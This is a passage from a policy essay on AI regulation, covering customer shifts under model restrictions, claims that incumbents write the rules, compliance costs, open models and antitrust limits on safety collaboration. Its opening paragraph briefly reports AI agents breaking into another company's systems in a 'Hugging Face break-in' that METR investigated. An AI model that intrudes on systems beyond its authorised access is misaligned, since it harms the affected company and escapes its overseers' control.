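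The outside evaluator METR investigated what the agents did in the Hugging Face break-in, but this is weak evidence that companies remained open after June. The agents had entered another company's systems, so OpenAI could not have counted on keeping the incident quiet, and q in the reporting model was close to 1. A flaw known only to the developer would better test its willingness to report.

### Who gains customers when officials restrict one model

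A company whose model is under restriction can lose customers even if the restriction is short. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses in June to find every internal tool that relied on Fable 5 or Mythos 5 and consider disabling it or sending its requests to a different model. A business that has connected a second supplier may keep using it after the restriction ends.

Nobody has published figures on how many customers left Anthropic. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so some customers could switch without changing supplier. The damage would have been greater for a company with only one competitive model. OpenAI's loss was different because its customers had to wait longer for GPT-5.6 but did not have to rebuild anything.

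Foreign customers have another reason to look for suppliers outside the United States, because the American government can cut off access for them alone. Cohere, a Canadian developer, markets itself as an alternative to the American companies. In April it agreed to buy Germany's Aleph Alpha, which would create a company worth about $20 billion, according to Fortune (2026). An American policy meant to keep AI from hostile governments could therefore help competitors in friendly countries.

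Officials also affect competition among customers. When Lutnick partly reopened Mythos 5, a bank on his list of approved organisations could look for weaknesses in its own software before an unlisted rival could. An approved cybersecurity firm could offer a service that unapproved competitors could not match. Even if officials choose customers honestly, those left out cannot tell whether they failed a security check or lacked the right contacts.

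Developers can also favour some companies over others. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected partners exclusive access to an early version of Mythos to find vulnerabilities in important software. *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, reports that an analysis in ProMarket argued this arrangement might violate antitrust law. Staged access may still be the safest way to release a dangerous model. Whoever runs it could make it fairer by publishing the criteria for access, explaining refusals and setting a date for wider access.

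### The charge that incumbents write the rules

A common standard would make it harder for officials to favour one developer over another, but it could favour large developers over smaller ones. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through complicated certification. Startups would find it much harder. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, suggested that costly safety systems could keep out smaller competitors and make the big laboratories look like safer investments.

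Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, accuses the big American companies of forming a cartel. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies both defining them and deciding how fast the technology develops. His essay, Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, compares their plans to credit ratings. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three agencies whose ratings could be used in its capital rules for financial firms, and it never published criteria for others to qualify. Bond issuers paid the agencies to rate their bonds. The agencies later gave their top rating to mortgage securities that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis.

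The comparison with credit rating agencies suggests that a regulator should publish how an evaluator can qualify and should not let developers choose and pay evaluators without supervision. The FRONTIER Act would follow the first recommendation but only partly follow the second, because developers would still choose their licensed verifiers. Publishing the criteria may not be enough to create competition. Congress created a registration process for rating agencies in 2006, and several more have registered since, but the same three firms still issue the great majority of ratings.

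Gomez has a commercial interest in the argument, since Cohere would gain if customers distrusted its larger American rivals, though he could still be right. He told a conference in Toronto that solutions should come from the public and government in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). His position is closer to a federal statute than to the voluntary industry body that Hassabis proposed.

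Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video startup Argil, makes a related complaint about Amodei's November essay. He thinks that rules aimed only at laboratories that can afford many lawyers will let those laboratories write the rules and keep others out. He also objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could stop a model. The June directive partly supports that objection. A court hearing and a published standard would address part of it, and Anthropic's October draft bill includes the hearing.

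The usual reply to these critics is that small companies would be exempt, as they would be under Anthropic's June framework. But The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that Anthropic wants to eventually replace computing thresholds with thresholds based on what models can do, because dangerous abilities will need less computing power over time. That would be better for safety, but it would weaken the exemption because a small company with an unusually capable model could then come under the rules.

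An exemption also does little to change who writes the tests. A test designed around the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic already use could be hard to pass for a newcomer whose safeguards are different but equally effective. Brookings' July commentary *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends making the standards enforceable and including governments and civil society in writing them. Smaller developers and their customers would need to be included too, or government officials could end up relying on the large companies for technical advice.

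### What compliance might cost

Few cost figures have been published. *The American Conservative* reports the largest, saying that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, or 40% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. No bill requires a contract of that size, so the figure is better evidence of what Anthropic can afford than of what a smaller developer would have to pay.

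Fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. Suppose an audit and the staff to support it cost $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million a year, but only 0.05% for one earning $20 billion. The FRONTIER Act's middle tier includes companies with just over $50 million in revenue across three years. At $10 million a year, the audit would take 60% of that revenue. But companies in this tier must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the same three years, so the audit would add only about 3% to their spending, which their investors could probably cover.

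The lowest tier covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to reach that threshold. At $2 an hour, the computing alone would cost about $140 million. A report on the model and a system for reporting incidents would add little to that cost.

A newcomer may lose more money from delay than from paperwork. A large company can keep selling its older models while it waits two months for a test, but a startup with only one model has no income during the wait. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by requiring no approval before release. Smaller companies could also end up paying for audits from which the law exempts them, if banks and hospitals began to demand the same audits from every supplier.

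### Open models

Developers of open models worry about rules that assume the developer keeps control of its model. Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter supporting open models. It began with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Palantir, and had more than 50 when Cohere joined, according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*. Several signatories are among the richest companies in the world, so the dispute over open models is not simply between small companies and large ones. Nvidia profits when more organisations run their own models, because many of them will buy its chips.

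The same rule can affect open and closed models differently. If a law requires developers to watch for misuse, a company that runs its model on its own servers can comply by checking users' requests, but a company that has published its model's weights cannot see what people do with them. It also cannot recall the weights if officials order a suspension, and users can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards. Amodei's November proposal would let authorities block models whose protection does not match their abilities, and an open model above a certain level of ability might never meet that standard.

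That result may be justified for the most dangerous abilities. A developer that cannot correct a mistake after release should have to be more confident in a model's safety before releasing it. But if lawmakers ban the most capable open models, they should do so explicitly, after debating the harm to researchers and competition, rather than through a technical requirement that only closed models can satisfy.

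A laboratory that spends heavily on research but gives its models away could fall under Anthropic's framework because of its spending alone, while its low revenue would keep it in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier. The Act would therefore be easier on open developers, even if their models were as dangerous as closed ones.

### When safety cooperation becomes collusion

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Two developers that agreed to slow down together could violate it, but it does not stop a developer from slowing down on its own, as Anthropic did in November.

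Many kinds of cooperation on safety are probably lawful. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. AI developers could share new jailbreaks and ways of blocking them on similar terms. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* warns that talks about release dates, training budgets or the pace of development are riskier, because companies compete on these. A shared safety test falls in between. It can keep a dangerous model off the market, but a company that helps set the pass mark can set it where a rival will fail.

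Amodei asked in September for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss certain safety measures. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request by AI companies for a much broader exemption, which would let them coordinate a slowdown. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the companies did not need a waiver to work together on safety, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. By then, OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

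Officials were unsympathetic to the industry's push for an antitrust waiver. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," said Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Lawmakers and smaller technology companies also worried that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust work, offered to meet any frontier lab with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, who held that job under Biden, thought companies needed no exemption for legitimate safety work because the law does not prohibit it.

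Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the government. One cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept safety as a reason for suppressing competition. That precedent would make a collective slowdown hard to defend, even if the companies were sincerely concerned about safety.

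Developers currently have little official guidance on cooperating with competitors. The government withdrew its general guidelines in December 2024. It began asking for comments on a replacement in February 2026, but had not issued one by July, according to aicentral. Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a planned project. A favourable answer does not prevent private lawsuits, though courts may give it some weight.

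On 18 September, four consumers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that they agreed to slow the improvement of their products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not claim that the safety concerns are false. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the risk. They want triple damages, as the Sherman Act allows. They still have to show that the companies made an agreement, since executives can publicly support the same idea without promising one another anything.

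Encouragement from the White House would not necessarily protect the companies from antitrust liability. In 1940, the Supreme Court ruled that federal officials' knowledge and tacit approval of a price-fixing scheme did not excuse the oil companies involved. A statute could avoid much of the problem by requiring each developer to meet the same safety standard, or to wait the same number of days before using a new model to build the next one. Developers could then comply without making any agreement with each other.
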